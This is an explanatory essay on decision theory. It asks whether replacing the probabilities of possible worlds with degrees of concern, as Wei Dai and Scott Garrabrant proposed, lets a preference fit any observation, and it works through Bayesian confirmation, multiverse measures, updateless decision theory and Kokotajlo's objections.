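# Can a preference over possible worlds explain any observation?

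## What does it mean for a preference over worlds to explain an observation?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. The standard account treats beliefs and desires as separate. Beliefs assign probabilities to the ways the world might be, and desires assign values to what might happen in each. Some theorists want to drop beliefs and treat the probabilities of worlds as measures of how much the agent cares about each world, so that its whole outlook becomes a single preference. Their critics reply that an agent free to choose how much it cares about each world can make its preference fit any observation, and that the preference therefore explains nothing. Judging that reply requires the arithmetic of decision theory and a standard for what counts as explaining an observation.

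### Worlds and expected utility

A world, as philosophers use the word, is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. An agent does not know which world is its own, so it gives each one a probability, and these numbers add up to one. A utility function is a further set of numbers, which state how good the result of each act would be in each world by the agent's own lights. Expected utility combines the two:

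EU(a) = Σ_w p(w) × u(a, w)

To evaluate an act a, the agent multiplies the probability of each world w by the utility of doing a in w, then adds up the products. Under orthodox theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the same sum in the notation of Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) remains the best-known treatment of choice under uncertainty. Savage strictly separated an agent's beliefs, which are about "states" (the features of the world outside its control), from its desires, which are about outcomes.

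The encyclopedia illustrates the scheme with a walk that may turn out wet, and some invented utilities make it a calculation. (Strictly, "wet" lumps together a vast number of worlds, but two columns are enough here.)

| | Dry world | Wet world |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the agent gives the wet world a probability of 0.3. Walking without the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and walking with it has 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. At a probability of 0.5, the expected utilities are 5 and 6, so the agent takes it. The agent's choice changes at a probability of 0.4, where the two options have equal expected utility.

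The figure of 6 is defined by comparing carrying the umbrella with a gamble between the best and worst results in the table, an idea that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. If the agent is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best result and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, then carrying the umbrella lies six tenths of the way up its scale. The zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, like those of a thermometer, but the agent's preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between results.

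This sum uses the probabilities only as multipliers, so the totals would be the same if the multipliers were degrees of concern, as they are under the caring interpretation of probability.

### Why a multiverse needs a measure

So far we have assumed that only one world is real and that the agent is uncertain which one it is. A multiverse is a collection of worlds that are all real, but several unrelated theories use the term. In cosmology it usually refers to eternal inflation, a very fast expansion of space that stops in some regions and continues forever in others, so that new "universes" keep forming. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) stresses that this hypothesis is unverified and differs from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose multiverse is more abstract. The broadest version counts every mathematically possible world as real.

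If all the worlds are real, there is no point in asking which one is. An inhabitant can still ask what to expect next, since worlds containing someone just like her will go different ways. In a finite spacetime, she can answer by counting. The relative probability of two events is the number of times one occurs divided by the number of times the other does, as the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin explains in *Global structure of the multiverse and the measure problem* (2013). Under eternal inflation, counting fails because every event with any chance of happening happens infinitely often, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

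Vilenkin illustrates the problem with the natural numbers. If we count them in the usual order, the share of odd numbers approaches one half. If we instead count two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), the share approaches two thirds, even though no number has been added or left out. We can insist on the usual order for the natural numbers, but no order is so plainly right for an eternally inflating spacetime.

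The theory lacks a measure, which assigns non-negative weights to worlds or sets of worlds, usually adding up to one. Different measures can give very different probabilities. *On making predictions in a multiverse* considers two kinds of universe, one of them ten billion times larger than the other. If the kinds are equally common, a measure that counts universes gives each kind a probability of one half, while a measure that weights them by volume gives the larger kind a probability of nearly one. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) describes proposed measures under which observers formed by chance fluctuations, known as Boltzmann brains, vastly outnumber observers with an ordinary cosmic history like ours. Physicists discard such measures, which shows that a measure can affect what people should expect to see. They have not agreed on a replacement, although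 *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) judges that most approaches lead to similar conclusions.

We have even less basis for choosing weights in the multiverse of all mathematically possible worlds. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, points out that before any observation an agent seems to have no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. If every world in an infinite list has the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if every world has weight zero, the total is zero, so no equal weight gives a total of one.

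The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *Parallel Universes* that our universe's apparent simplicity has led many people to look for a measure based on complexity. A simplicity weighting gives a world more weight the shorter the computer program that generates it, typically halving the weight for each extra binary digit. A world where the sun rises every day therefore outweighs one where it rises every day until a stated date. The weighting depends on the programming language used, because the length of a program does.

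### What a theory has to risk

In *Science* (1957), a lecture he later printed in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper recalled meeting the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced human behaviour to feelings of inferiority, in Vienna in 1919. Popper described a child's case that did not seem to him to fit the theory, and Adler easily analysed it without ever having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any behaviour this way. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers thought the theory was strong because it always fitted, but Popper considered this a weakness.

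Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's general relativity, which implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper concluded from such cases that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a criterion called falsifiability. He also held that a theory is better the more it forbids. The criterion applies to how people defend a theory as well as to its content, since they can rescue almost any theory by reinterpreting it after the event. Popper therefore wanted them to settle beforehand what would refute it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* relates. He did not conclude that an unfalsifiable theory is false or worthless. He thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but that their clinical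 observations could not show it.

Falsifiability is a crude test for probabilistic theories, because they can make an event unlikely without ruling it out. Multiverse theories are an extreme case, since in them everything possible happens somewhere. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) reports that most cosmologists think the multiverse makes no testable predictions and is therefore not science, an opinion the paper tries to change. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), which defends inflation against its critics, offers a partial answer by arguing that everything that can happen will happen, but not with equal probability. On that view, once a measure is specified, evidence can count against the theory to varying degrees.

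Bayesian confirmation theory, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, says how. An observation e supports a hypothesis h if it raises the probability of h, that is, if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). For two rivals the rule is

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)

The odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities each hypothesis gave to that observation. So the observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, as Hawthorne puts it in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. An observation can support a hypothesis that remains improbable. For example, a positive test supports the diagnosis of a rare disease even when the patient is probably still healthy.

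A theory that fits whatever happens cannot count both an observation and its absence as support. P(h) is an average of P(h | e) and P(h | not-e), weighted by the probabilities of e and not-e, so it cannot be lower than both. If e would support h, then the absence of e must count against h. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's accusation as evidence of a father's guilt, but would have taken the child's silence as evidence of guilt too. The psychiatrist may have good grounds for suspicion, but the child's response cannot be one of them if either response would have been taken as evidence of guilt.

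A theory that can fit any result may gain no support from the result that occurs. For example, a wheel can stop at any of ten positions. The "blank" theory is that nothing is known about the wheel, so it gives each position a probability of 0.1. The "elastic" theory is that a hidden magnet fixes the result, but its holder says where the magnet is only after the wheel has stopped. The holder can then name a place for the magnet that made the result certain. But the ten possible results are incompatible, so they cannot all have had a probability of one. With no reason in advance to prefer any of the magnet's ten possible places, the holder must divide the theory's probability equally among them, so the theory as a whole also gives each position 0.1. The ratio in the formula is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so if the two theories begin at even odds, they stay there wherever the wheel stops.

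A third, "bold" theory gives position 7 a probability of 0.91 and every other position 0.01. Each of the three theories has a prior probability of one third.

| Result | Bold | Blank | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel stops at 7 | 82.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Wheel stops at 3 | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

When the wheel stops at 3, the elastic theory becomes more probable, but only by exactly as much as the blank theory does, because both gain from the bold theory's failure. Positing a magnet has therefore gained no advantage over admitting ignorance. Someone who holds the elastic theory could change that by saying beforehand that the magnet is probably near 3, but the theory would then become less probable relative to the blank theory if the wheel stopped far from 3.

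### Two senses of "observation"

By this standard, a preference over worlds explains an observation only if it made that observation more probable than some rival account did. A utility function alone doesn't make any weather more probable. The 6 in the umbrella table is how much the agent would value a dry walk under an umbrella in the rain. In the standard theory, the probability of rain comes from p(w).

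But an "observation" can be the agent's own or an onlooker's. The question just raised is whether an agent's values can explain what the agent itself sees. An onlooker who wants to know why the agent acts as it does would ask instead whether a preference can explain whatever the onlooker sees the agent do. Popper's complaint about Adler concerns this second question, since the evidence in the drowning case is a man's behaviour and the suspect theory is about his motives.

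A preference over worlds can explain what someone does without explaining what she observes. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* wondered why anybody should keep to simple worlds instead of adopting a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out as one would like. To adapt that example, suppose someone puts nearly all her weight on worlds in which a thousand dollars appears in her bank account overnight, and spends accordingly. Those weights explain her spending very well, but in the morning the money is not there. The weights did not make that balance likely, and if they represent only what she cares about, it is unclear whether they were meant to.

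An onlooker sees only an agent's acts and has to infer the attitudes behind them. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function on which the agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that these functions need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but may still be the best explanation of the agent's preferences.

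How much this explains depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice, and on that view "she took the umbrella because she preferred to" says little more than that she took it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that underlies and explains the choice. Even then, the onlooker has to commit to the agent's probabilities and utilities before he sees what she does. If he holds the utilities in the umbrella table fixed and sets her probability of rain at 0.3, he predicts that she will leave the umbrella at home, and he can be wrong. But if he picks a probability above or below 0.4 after seeing whether she takes it, he can fit either choice, like the man with the magnets.

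## How can degrees of concern for worlds take the place of probabilities?

Wei Dai arrived at the caring interpretation because he was dissatisfied with every other account of what the probabilities of worlds measure. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, posted by December 2009, he asks what an agent's weights on possible worlds mean before it has observed anything. On the usual account, only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Dai finds it arbitrary that one possible world should be real and not another. He adds that we would have to be very lucky to be here, since most possible worlds contain no life. We also know nothing about whatever process made one world real, so we have nothing to base the weights on.

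Another interpretation is that all the worlds are real and the weights are the agent's beliefs about which one it inhabits. But as we saw, the agent then has no reason to favour any world and yet cannot weight them all equally. Others hold that some worlds are more real than others, and that the weights measure this "reality fluid". Dai replies that we have no idea why one world should have more of it than another. The remaining interpretation is that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. Dai combines this with the view that all the worlds are real.

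Dai objects more generally that weights chosen before any observation should express total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information. An agent that weights worlds by simplicity, for example, needs a reason for its choice of programming language. Evolution might supply that reason by having built some knowledge of the world into our genes. Dai replies that if we trust evolution as a kind of learning process, it must have had a starting point too, which would also need a justification.

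The weights are just as arbitrary on the caring interpretation, but we are used to values being arbitrary. A man who cares more about his own village than the next one may have no argument for it, but few of us would say he has his facts wrong. Dai leans towards the caring interpretation for this reason, though he notes that it adds another hard problem to the question of what to value, which may never have an answer.

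This will not persuade anyone who is content with arbitrary starting beliefs. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, finds that attitude appealing until he imagines a friend who believes there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. The friend seems to be wrong, not just to have unusual tastes. The example is also awkward for Dai, because on the caring interpretation the friend's starting weights are something like a taste.

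### A multiverse with no measure of existence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out a fuller version of the caring interpretation in early 2014. He believes that every mathematically possible world is real and that no measure makes some worlds exist more, or more likely to exist, than others. To show that he can still have preferences about them, he imagines hearing about creatures in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The creatures have built a civilisation, and one of them has invented a doomsday device. Garrabrant hopes that they survive, even if he will never learn the outcome. He still hopes so after hearing that nobody is running the simulation any more, because the rule and the starting grid determine their fate whether or not a computer works it out.

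Then he hears that the rule is not simple after all and takes millions of binary digits to write down. He still hopes the creatures survive, but much less. It matters more to him that interesting lives come from simple beginnings, which he calls a personal preference. He therefore weights his concern for worlds by their simplicity.

Replacing probabilities with degrees of concern leaves Garrabrant's decisions unchanged. Someone who believes that simple worlds are likelier multiplies utilities by a simplicity weighting, and Garrabrant multiplies them by the same numbers because simple worlds matter more to him. He isn't sure whether his own world or the Game of Life is simpler, but he doesn't neglect his own world because he can affect it far more.

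Belief in simple worlds also makes us expect things, such as tomorrow's sunrise, and it is less obvious how concern could do that. Garrabrant answers that he cares more about what he does in the cases where he sees orderly things, so he prepares for orderly things, and he asks how this differs from expecting them. Matolcsi similarly says that anticipating an event means betting some of one's time on thinking through its consequences, and being surprised means having lost such a bet. But a householder may prepare more carefully for a fire than for a quiet night, because more is at stake, and still expect the quiet night. To infer her expectations from her preparations, we would have to compare events with equal stakes, so that her preparations depend only on the weight she gives each event. Garrabrant can accept this, since his weights are the same as the believer's, but he has to say that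 expectation is nothing more than that weight.

Garrabrant does not accept that, if no measure favours simple worlds, the apparent simplicity of ours is a coincidence that needs explaining. A coincidence is something improbable, and he asks by what measure a simple world would be improbable. He admits that his view is a little fuzzy here. His refusal is consistent, but it means he can't give a Bayesian explanation of the simplicity, because he has given up the probabilities of worlds that such an explanation would use.

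Some readers also found it unfair to care less about people because they live under complicated physical laws. Dai offered Garrabrant a way to treat everyone alike, using a computer that reads an endless string of binary digits and runs whatever program the string begins with. One string in 1,024 begins with a given program of ten digits, but only about one in a billion begins with a given program of thirty digits. Someone who cares equally about every string will therefore care roughly a million times as much about the world that the shorter program generates, because a larger share of strings produces it. Garrabrant agreed that this matched his intuition. The arbitrariness remains, because one still has to choose the computer, and caring "equally" about infinitely many strings already relies on a measure over them.

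### Caring about a world and wanting it

Caring about a world here means giving weight to what happens in it, which is different from hoping that it is the real one. Garrabrant illustrates the difference with a bent coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.9. On the caring interpretation, this means that he cares nine times as much about what happens in the worlds where it lands heads. He would therefore rather have a dollar if it lands heads than a dollar if it lands tails, but this doesn't imply that he wants it to land heads. One commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* took caring to mean hoping, and called the interpretation bizarre because a person who cares about living until tomorrow does not give death a probability of zero.

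We can check this by supposing that he dislikes heads because it means working at the weekend, which is 50 units worse for him than tails, and that a dollar is worth one unit. With no bet, his total is 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 0 = −45. Getting a dollar if heads comes up raises it to 0.9 × (−49) + 0.1 × 0 = −44.1, while getting a dollar if tails comes up raises it to 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 1 = −44.9. He therefore bets on heads while hoping for tails, as anyone who believed heads was likely might. His dislike of heads is part of his utility function, and the 0.9 is part of his caring measure.

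Another reader asked Garrabrant why he had never walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. This question again confuses the two attitudes. Caring hard about winning means giving it a high utility, which gamblers already do without improving their results. As someone else pointed out in the same discussion, the relevant attitude is caring about what happens only in the worlds where one wins. Suppose a roulette wheel has 37 slots and a bet on a single number pays 35 dollars for each dollar staked. With ordinary weights, staking a dollar is worth (1/37) × 35 − (36/37) × 1, a loss of about 3 cents. A gambler who puts 0.99 of her concern on the winning worlds values the same bet at 0.99 × 35 − 0.01 × 1, or about 34.6 dollars, so she will stake everything she has. She does not think this makes the ball land on her number. She expects versions of her to lose as well as win, but she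 cares very little about what happens to the ones who lose.

Garrabrant argues against adopting the gambler's weights just to enjoy the results, because changing his weights would itself be an act, which he would have to judge by his current weights. He currently cares about the worlds in which the new, reckless Garrabrant is ruined. Dai makes the same comparison in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, noting that we don't rewrite our utility functions to give everything infinite utility, though that too would make us easy to satisfy. This reply shows why someone with ordinary concerns has no reason to abandon them, but it gives no argument to someone who starts with the gambler's concerns. Critics infer from this that concern can be made to fit any observation.

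### Choosing a policy

Dai says that the caring interpretation fits well with updateless decision theory, which he had already proposed for other reasons. A policy is a rule that states what an agent does after each possible sequence of observations. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its initial weights, and then follows it without revising those weights. If c(w) is its concern for world w, o(w) is what it observes there, and π is a policy, it maximises

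V(π) = Σ_w c(w) × u(π(o(w)), w)

An agent that never revises its weights can still learn from experience. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example has the same utilities but now also has a barometer. It puts 0.24 of its concern on wet worlds where the barometer is falling and 0.06 on wet worlds where it is steady. It puts 0.14 on dry worlds where the barometer is falling and 0.56 on dry worlds where it is steady. The agent can choose among four policies.

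| Policy | From worlds with a falling barometer | From worlds with a steady barometer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella only if falling | 0.38 × 6 = 2.28 | 0.56 × 10 = 5.60 | 7.88 |
| Never take it | 0.14 × 10 = 1.40 | 0.56 × 10 = 5.60 | 7.00 |
| Always take it | 0.38 × 6 = 2.28 | 0.62 × 6 = 3.72 | 6.00 |
| Take it only if steady | 0.14 × 10 = 1.40 | 0.62 × 6 = 3.72 | 5.12 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only when the barometer is falling. A Bayesian who uses the same numbers as her prior probabilities makes the same choices by updating on each observation. When she sees the barometer falling, she raises her probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth about 3.7, and taking it is worth 6. When she sees the barometer steady, she lowers her probability of rain to about 0.1, and leaving the umbrella at home is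 worth about 9.

The two methods agree because the total splits into a part for each observation. What the agent does when the barometer is steady makes no difference in the worlds where it is falling, so the agent can choose the best act for each reading separately. For the falling worlds, the updateless agent compares 1.40 with 2.28. The Bayesian divides both figures by 0.38, which does not change their order. The same holds for any observation with a positive weight, including a long record of coin tosses. A commenter asked Dai whether the caring interpretation made the observed frequencies of heads and tails meaningless. It does not, because an agent whose concern covers worlds with many kinds of coin will bet differently after a long run of heads, just as a Bayesian would.

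The agreement fails when an act in one world affects what happens in another. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. By her initial weights, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But an agent who has seen tails and updated gives heads a probability of zero, so by her new probabilities paying just loses $100.

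Not everyone agrees that she should pay, but if she should, the caring interpretation explains why. If her weights measure concern and all the worlds are real, she is giving up $100 in one world to secure $10,000 in another that she cares about equally, whereas if her weights were beliefs, she would be paying for the sake of a possibility she knows did not happen.

This also helps answer a question another commenter asked Dai. Suppose an altruist has seen a coin land tails and still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. She is surely almost certain of tails in her own world, so what does that certainty measure? The best suggestion in that discussion is that a probability combines how much she cares about a world with how much she can influence it. In an ordinary bet, she still cares about the heads-worlds as much as ever, but she can leave them out of the calculation because nothing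 she does now affects them.

Choosing by policy can also settle what to do when the probability is unclear. Matolcsi discusses the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers put to sleep after telling her that they will toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of a half, because the coin is fair, and others say a third, because in the long run only a third of such wakings follow heads. Suppose they offer her a bet at each waking that gains $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. By the weights she had beforehand, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, because she loses $1 twice if the coin lands tails. She is therefore indifferent, like someone who gives heads a third.

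The answer changes with what she can win. Matolcsi replaces the money with a piece of chocolate. At each waking, she chooses between getting the chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting it with an independent chance p. If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when p is a third. If the second adds nothing, she wants only to maximise her chance of at least one chocolate. Betting on heads gives her a chance of a half, while the other option gives her p after heads and 2p − p² after tails, which average to a half when p is about 0.382. So if we define her probability by her betting odds, it depends on how she values a repeated experience. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions like rain, but for questions about copies and simulations he asks only which act leads to better results. Bringing an umbrella helps the versions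 of him in rainy worlds and burdens the versions in dry ones, and he still needs weights to compare them.

### What concern leaves over

Degrees of concern cannot replace every probability. Pi has the same digits in every mathematically possible world, so Garrabrant cannot divide his concern between worlds where its 10,000th digit is 3 and worlds where it is 7. Yet a person who has not calculated the digit is still uncertain about it, which philosophers call logical uncertainty. Garrabrant keeps ordinary probabilities for this kind of uncertainty, though he leaves open that he might one day count logically inconsistent worlds as real and assign them degrees of concern too. Even his preference for simple worlds relies on such probabilities, since he often does not know which of two worlds is simpler.

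The caring interpretation does not require anyone to favour simplicity either. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights are a moral choice, but says that he gives only about 0.1 per cent of his own concern to worlds because they are mathematically simple. He gives the rest to worlds for other reasons, such as being the most dramatic or the most beautiful. He suspects that people who claim to start with a pure simplicity weighting have cheated by coming to like simplicity only after seeing how well physics works.

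Yet he ends up acting much as Garrabrant does. He would expect the most dramatic worlds to contain dragons that ignore gravity, but he sees all objects fall alike, so he can help the dramatic worlds from here only by some hidden route. For example, a deity might raise its heirs in orderly-looking worlds and later put them in charge of a dramatic one. He gives such routes 0.1 per cent, then cuts that to a quarter because they are so contrived. Multiplied by the 99.9 per cent of his concern that goes to the dramatic worlds, this gives about 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the simple worlds. About four fifths of what he can achieve by his own values is therefore in the simple worlds, and further adjustments raise that share to 99 per cent.

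Matolcsi admits he more or less made these numbers up. The result depends most on how little weight he gives to the hidden routes. Someone who cared mainly about orderly-looking worlds with a deity behind them could do the same arithmetic, see the same falling objects, and devote her life to pleasing the deity.

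## Can concern for chosen worlds be made to fit any observation?

Ordinary experience gives someone devoted to a hidden deity no reason to give up that devotion. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in February 2014 that this problem is general. If people may decide how much each world matters to them, they can hold almost any theory and still behave sensibly, so their behaviour is no evidence for the theory.

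Kokotajlo was commenting on Benya's post *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) on LessWrong, an online forum where Dai and Garrabrant had also set out their views. The post discusses Garrabrant's multiverse, in which some continuation of your life has purple pumpkins about to fall from the sky. Garrabrant answers that you needn't prepare for them, because you care far more about the orderly worlds where none fall. People on the forum said that a strange theory "adds up to normality" when those who accept it keep acting as before.

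Kokotajlo had tried to make himself believe this theory two years earlier, but found an objection he could not answer. He offered to join Garrabrant if Garrabrant could answer it.

### Acting normally on a strange theory

Kokotajlo's claim is about actions, not beliefs. He says that whatever theory a person holds, she can pick values that make her act as other people do. In the umbrella example, her theory of the weather gives rain a probability of 0.9, while everyone else gives it 0.3. She can still act as they do by caring more about dry worlds.

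| | Dry world | Wet world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on her theory | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| How much she cares about what happens there | 7 | 1/3 |
| Product | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The products equal the ordinary probabilities. Walking without the umbrella again scores 7 and walking with it scores 6, so she leaves it at home, as her neighbours do, although she is nearly sure she will get wet.

The method works for almost any theory. If p(w) is the probability her theory gives to a world and n(w) is the probability a normal person gives it, she sets her concern for that world at n(w) / p(w). Her probability times her concern then equals n(w). The method fails only if her theory gives zero probability to a world that normal people take seriously, since no amount of concern can make the product positive. A multiverse that contains every world avoids this problem. If it also lacks a measure, there is no p(w)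 to correct, and she can set her concern equal to n(w). Kokotajlo called the manoeuvre "a fully general defense of any theory", and concluded that its success in Garrabrant's case was nothing special.

The belief that accompanies the normal behaviour may still be odd. Benya, who mostly agreed with Garrabrant, found one consequence unsettling. Suppose physicists discover a very simple rule that matches all their experiments. Another world might follow the same rule, except that somebody intervened in the Earth's history to stop orchids from evolving. Its physicists would do the same experiments and wrongly conclude that the simple rule alone had produced their world. For all we know, the rule alone produces a world without orchids, and it took an intervention to produce ours. There are so many ways to interfere with a simple world that, before considering how much each world matters, we should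 think it very unlikely that ours was left alone.

Benya answers that we should still act as if our world is simple. If everyone in our position does so, the people we care about most, those in the truly simple worlds, will get things right. One commenter objected that we find out whether a world is simple by looking at it, and ours looks simple. But Kokotajlo pointed out that the world without orchids looks simple too. On Benya's account, then, a person can think her world is probably not simple and still be right, by her own values, to act entirely on the assumption that it is.

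### A teapot between Mars and Jupiter

Kokotajlo's example used a weighting that is harder to defend than one based on simplicity. Suppose the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it, and suppose you believe that a teapot is orbiting the sun between Mars and Jupiter. Infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot. You can therefore "prove" your belief by questioning what probability is, then giving those copies more weight than all the others. If anyone accuses you of favouritism, you can reply that you value every person equally and have only chosen a measure over the copies. Garrabrant gave the same reply to the charge of being unfair to people in complicated worlds.

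Kokotajlo asked Garrabrant whether the two cases differed in principle. Garrabrant said that objectively they did not, but that from his own point of view simple worlds really are more important. He defended this view by comparing it with ethics.

The teapot is a good example because it is hard to rule out. Suppose you give all your weight to copies of yourself in worlds with a teapot, spread evenly over its possible positions in the orbit. A spacecraft then searches half of the orbit and finds nothing. Among the copies you care about, those who receive this report all have the teapot in the other half, so you will now bet at any odds that it is there. If a second spacecraft searches half of what remains and also finds nothing, you will bet the same way on the last quarter. You narrow down the location after each report, as a good reasoner would, but no failed search makes you less willing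 to bet that there is a teapot until the entire orbit has been searched.

### All the weight on one hypothesis

We can state the general case with the formula for choosing a policy. Let H be any hypothesis, such as that there is a teapot, and suppose an agent's caring measure c gives no weight to worlds where H is false. Suppose also that what she does in one world makes no difference in any other. The value of doing a after observing e is then

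V_e(a) = Σ c(w) × u(a, w), summed over the worlds where H is true and she observes e

If she cares about some H-worlds in which e occurs, she ranks her acts exactly as someone certain of H would. This holds for every observation that could occur in an H-world she cares about, even if it occurs far more often in worlds where H is false. If e never occurs in an H-world she cares about, there is nothing to add up, so V_e(a) is zero for every act and all her acts tie.

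Garrabrant's post *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* (2014) appeared two days before Benya's. In the discussion of it, a commenter called Squark said that on Garrabrant's view it is a valid option to care only about worlds in which God will speak to you from the heavens tomorrow at 14:15, and then to treat this as certain. Squark was not satisfied with such an "extremely lax approach", but had no compelling argument against it.

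Suppose that going to work tomorrow is worth 5 whatever happens, and that staying at home to listen is worth 100 if God speaks and 0 if he doesn't. Someone with these weights stays at home. At 14:16 she has heard nothing. Going to work late would still help her employer and earn her money, but she multiplies its value by zero, as she does the value of lying on the floor or setting fire to the house. Her weights give her no reason to do or avoid any of these things.

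Another commenter compared this to quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a person arranges to die in every branch of a many-worlds universe except those where he gets what he wants. Here nobody dies, so the disappointed versions survive, and the commenter asked what they should want. Garrabrant replied that if he saw he was not in an important world, he would work to improve the most important world he could still change. This is good advice for anyone who still gives some weight to worlds he considers less important. If the woman waiting for God had put 0.99 of her weight on worlds where he speaks and 0.01 on ordinary silent ones, then at 14:16 she would multiply the value of each option by 0.01 instead of zero. The options would keep the same order, so she would go to work.

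She may have some guidance even without that reserve if we drop the assumption that her acts affect only her own world. Suppose that in the worlds where God speaks, he first predicts whether she would have gone to work if he had stayed silent, and rewards her if she would have. Going to work at 14:16 is then part of the policy that does best in the worlds she cares about. Benya allows for such exceptions, noting that people in a complicated world might sometimes influence a simple one, as in counterfactual mugging.

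Squark's example specifies a date, which makes it weak as a way of holding on to a belief. A more cautious person would care only about worlds where God speaks at 14:15 on some day, without specifying which. After any number of silent afternoons, there would still be worlds where he speaks on a later one, so she would still have guidance and could stay at home for the rest of her life.

Her neighbours will want to tell her that she is mistaken, but one participant in the discussion argued that if you care only about worlds where God exists, and your idea of God is consistent, you should act as if he exists and are not objectively wrong. The neighbours can still truthfully tell her that God has not spoken, but she can agree with them and still stay at home tomorrow.

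### Two groups and a collider

In Kokotajlo's third example, reasonable people disagree. He imagined a future in which mathematicians can work out the predictions of simplicity weightings based on different programming languages, and society has split over which weighting to use. Physicists then build a big collider to run an experiment for which the weightings predict different results.

Suppose the first group's measure gives one result of an experiment a weight of 0.9, and the second group's measure gives it 0.1. The physicists run the experiment and that result occurs.

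If the weights are probabilities, the result favours the first group's measure by 0.9 / 0.1, or nine to one. Someone who thought the two measures equally likely beforehand should now give the first a probability of 90 per cent. If the result had not occurred, that would have favoured the second group's measure nine to one, so both groups risked getting evidence against their own measure.

If the weights measure concern, neither group took that risk. The first group cared more about worlds where the result occurs, and the second about worlds where it does not. Kokotajlo said the second group can remark that they seem to be in a more complicated world after all, and that they made no predictions for this to contradict. He thought this turned a scientific dispute into an ethical one that no experiment could influence.

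We might try to settle it with a bet. Suppose the second group sells the first a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the result occurs. The trade is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 cents to each group by its own weights, because the first gives 0.9 to the worlds where the result occurs and the second gives 0.9 to the worlds where it doesn't. When the result occurs, the second group is 50 cents poorer. It regrets the loss but has no reason to think that selling was a mistake, because it made the same sale in all the worlds where the result did not occur, and it mainly cares about those. Losing one bet wouldn't prove that a probability was wrong either, but it would give a believer a reason to revise her opinion of the measure she relied on. The second group has no such reason.

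The experiment can still influence some people. Suppose a woman gives half her concern to each of the two measures. Before the experiment, she would pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. Of her concern for worlds where the result occurs, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 comes from the first measure and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 from the second. Once she sees the result, 90% of her concern for the worlds she might be in therefore comes from the first measure. If the physicists then announce another run, and each measure gives the same weights again whatever happened before, she will pay up to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 cents for a ticket on it. She has moved towards the first group just as far as the onlooker who treats the weights as probabilities. But she can't describe this as finding out that the first group was right, only as being in a part of the multiverse where more of her concern came from the first measure.

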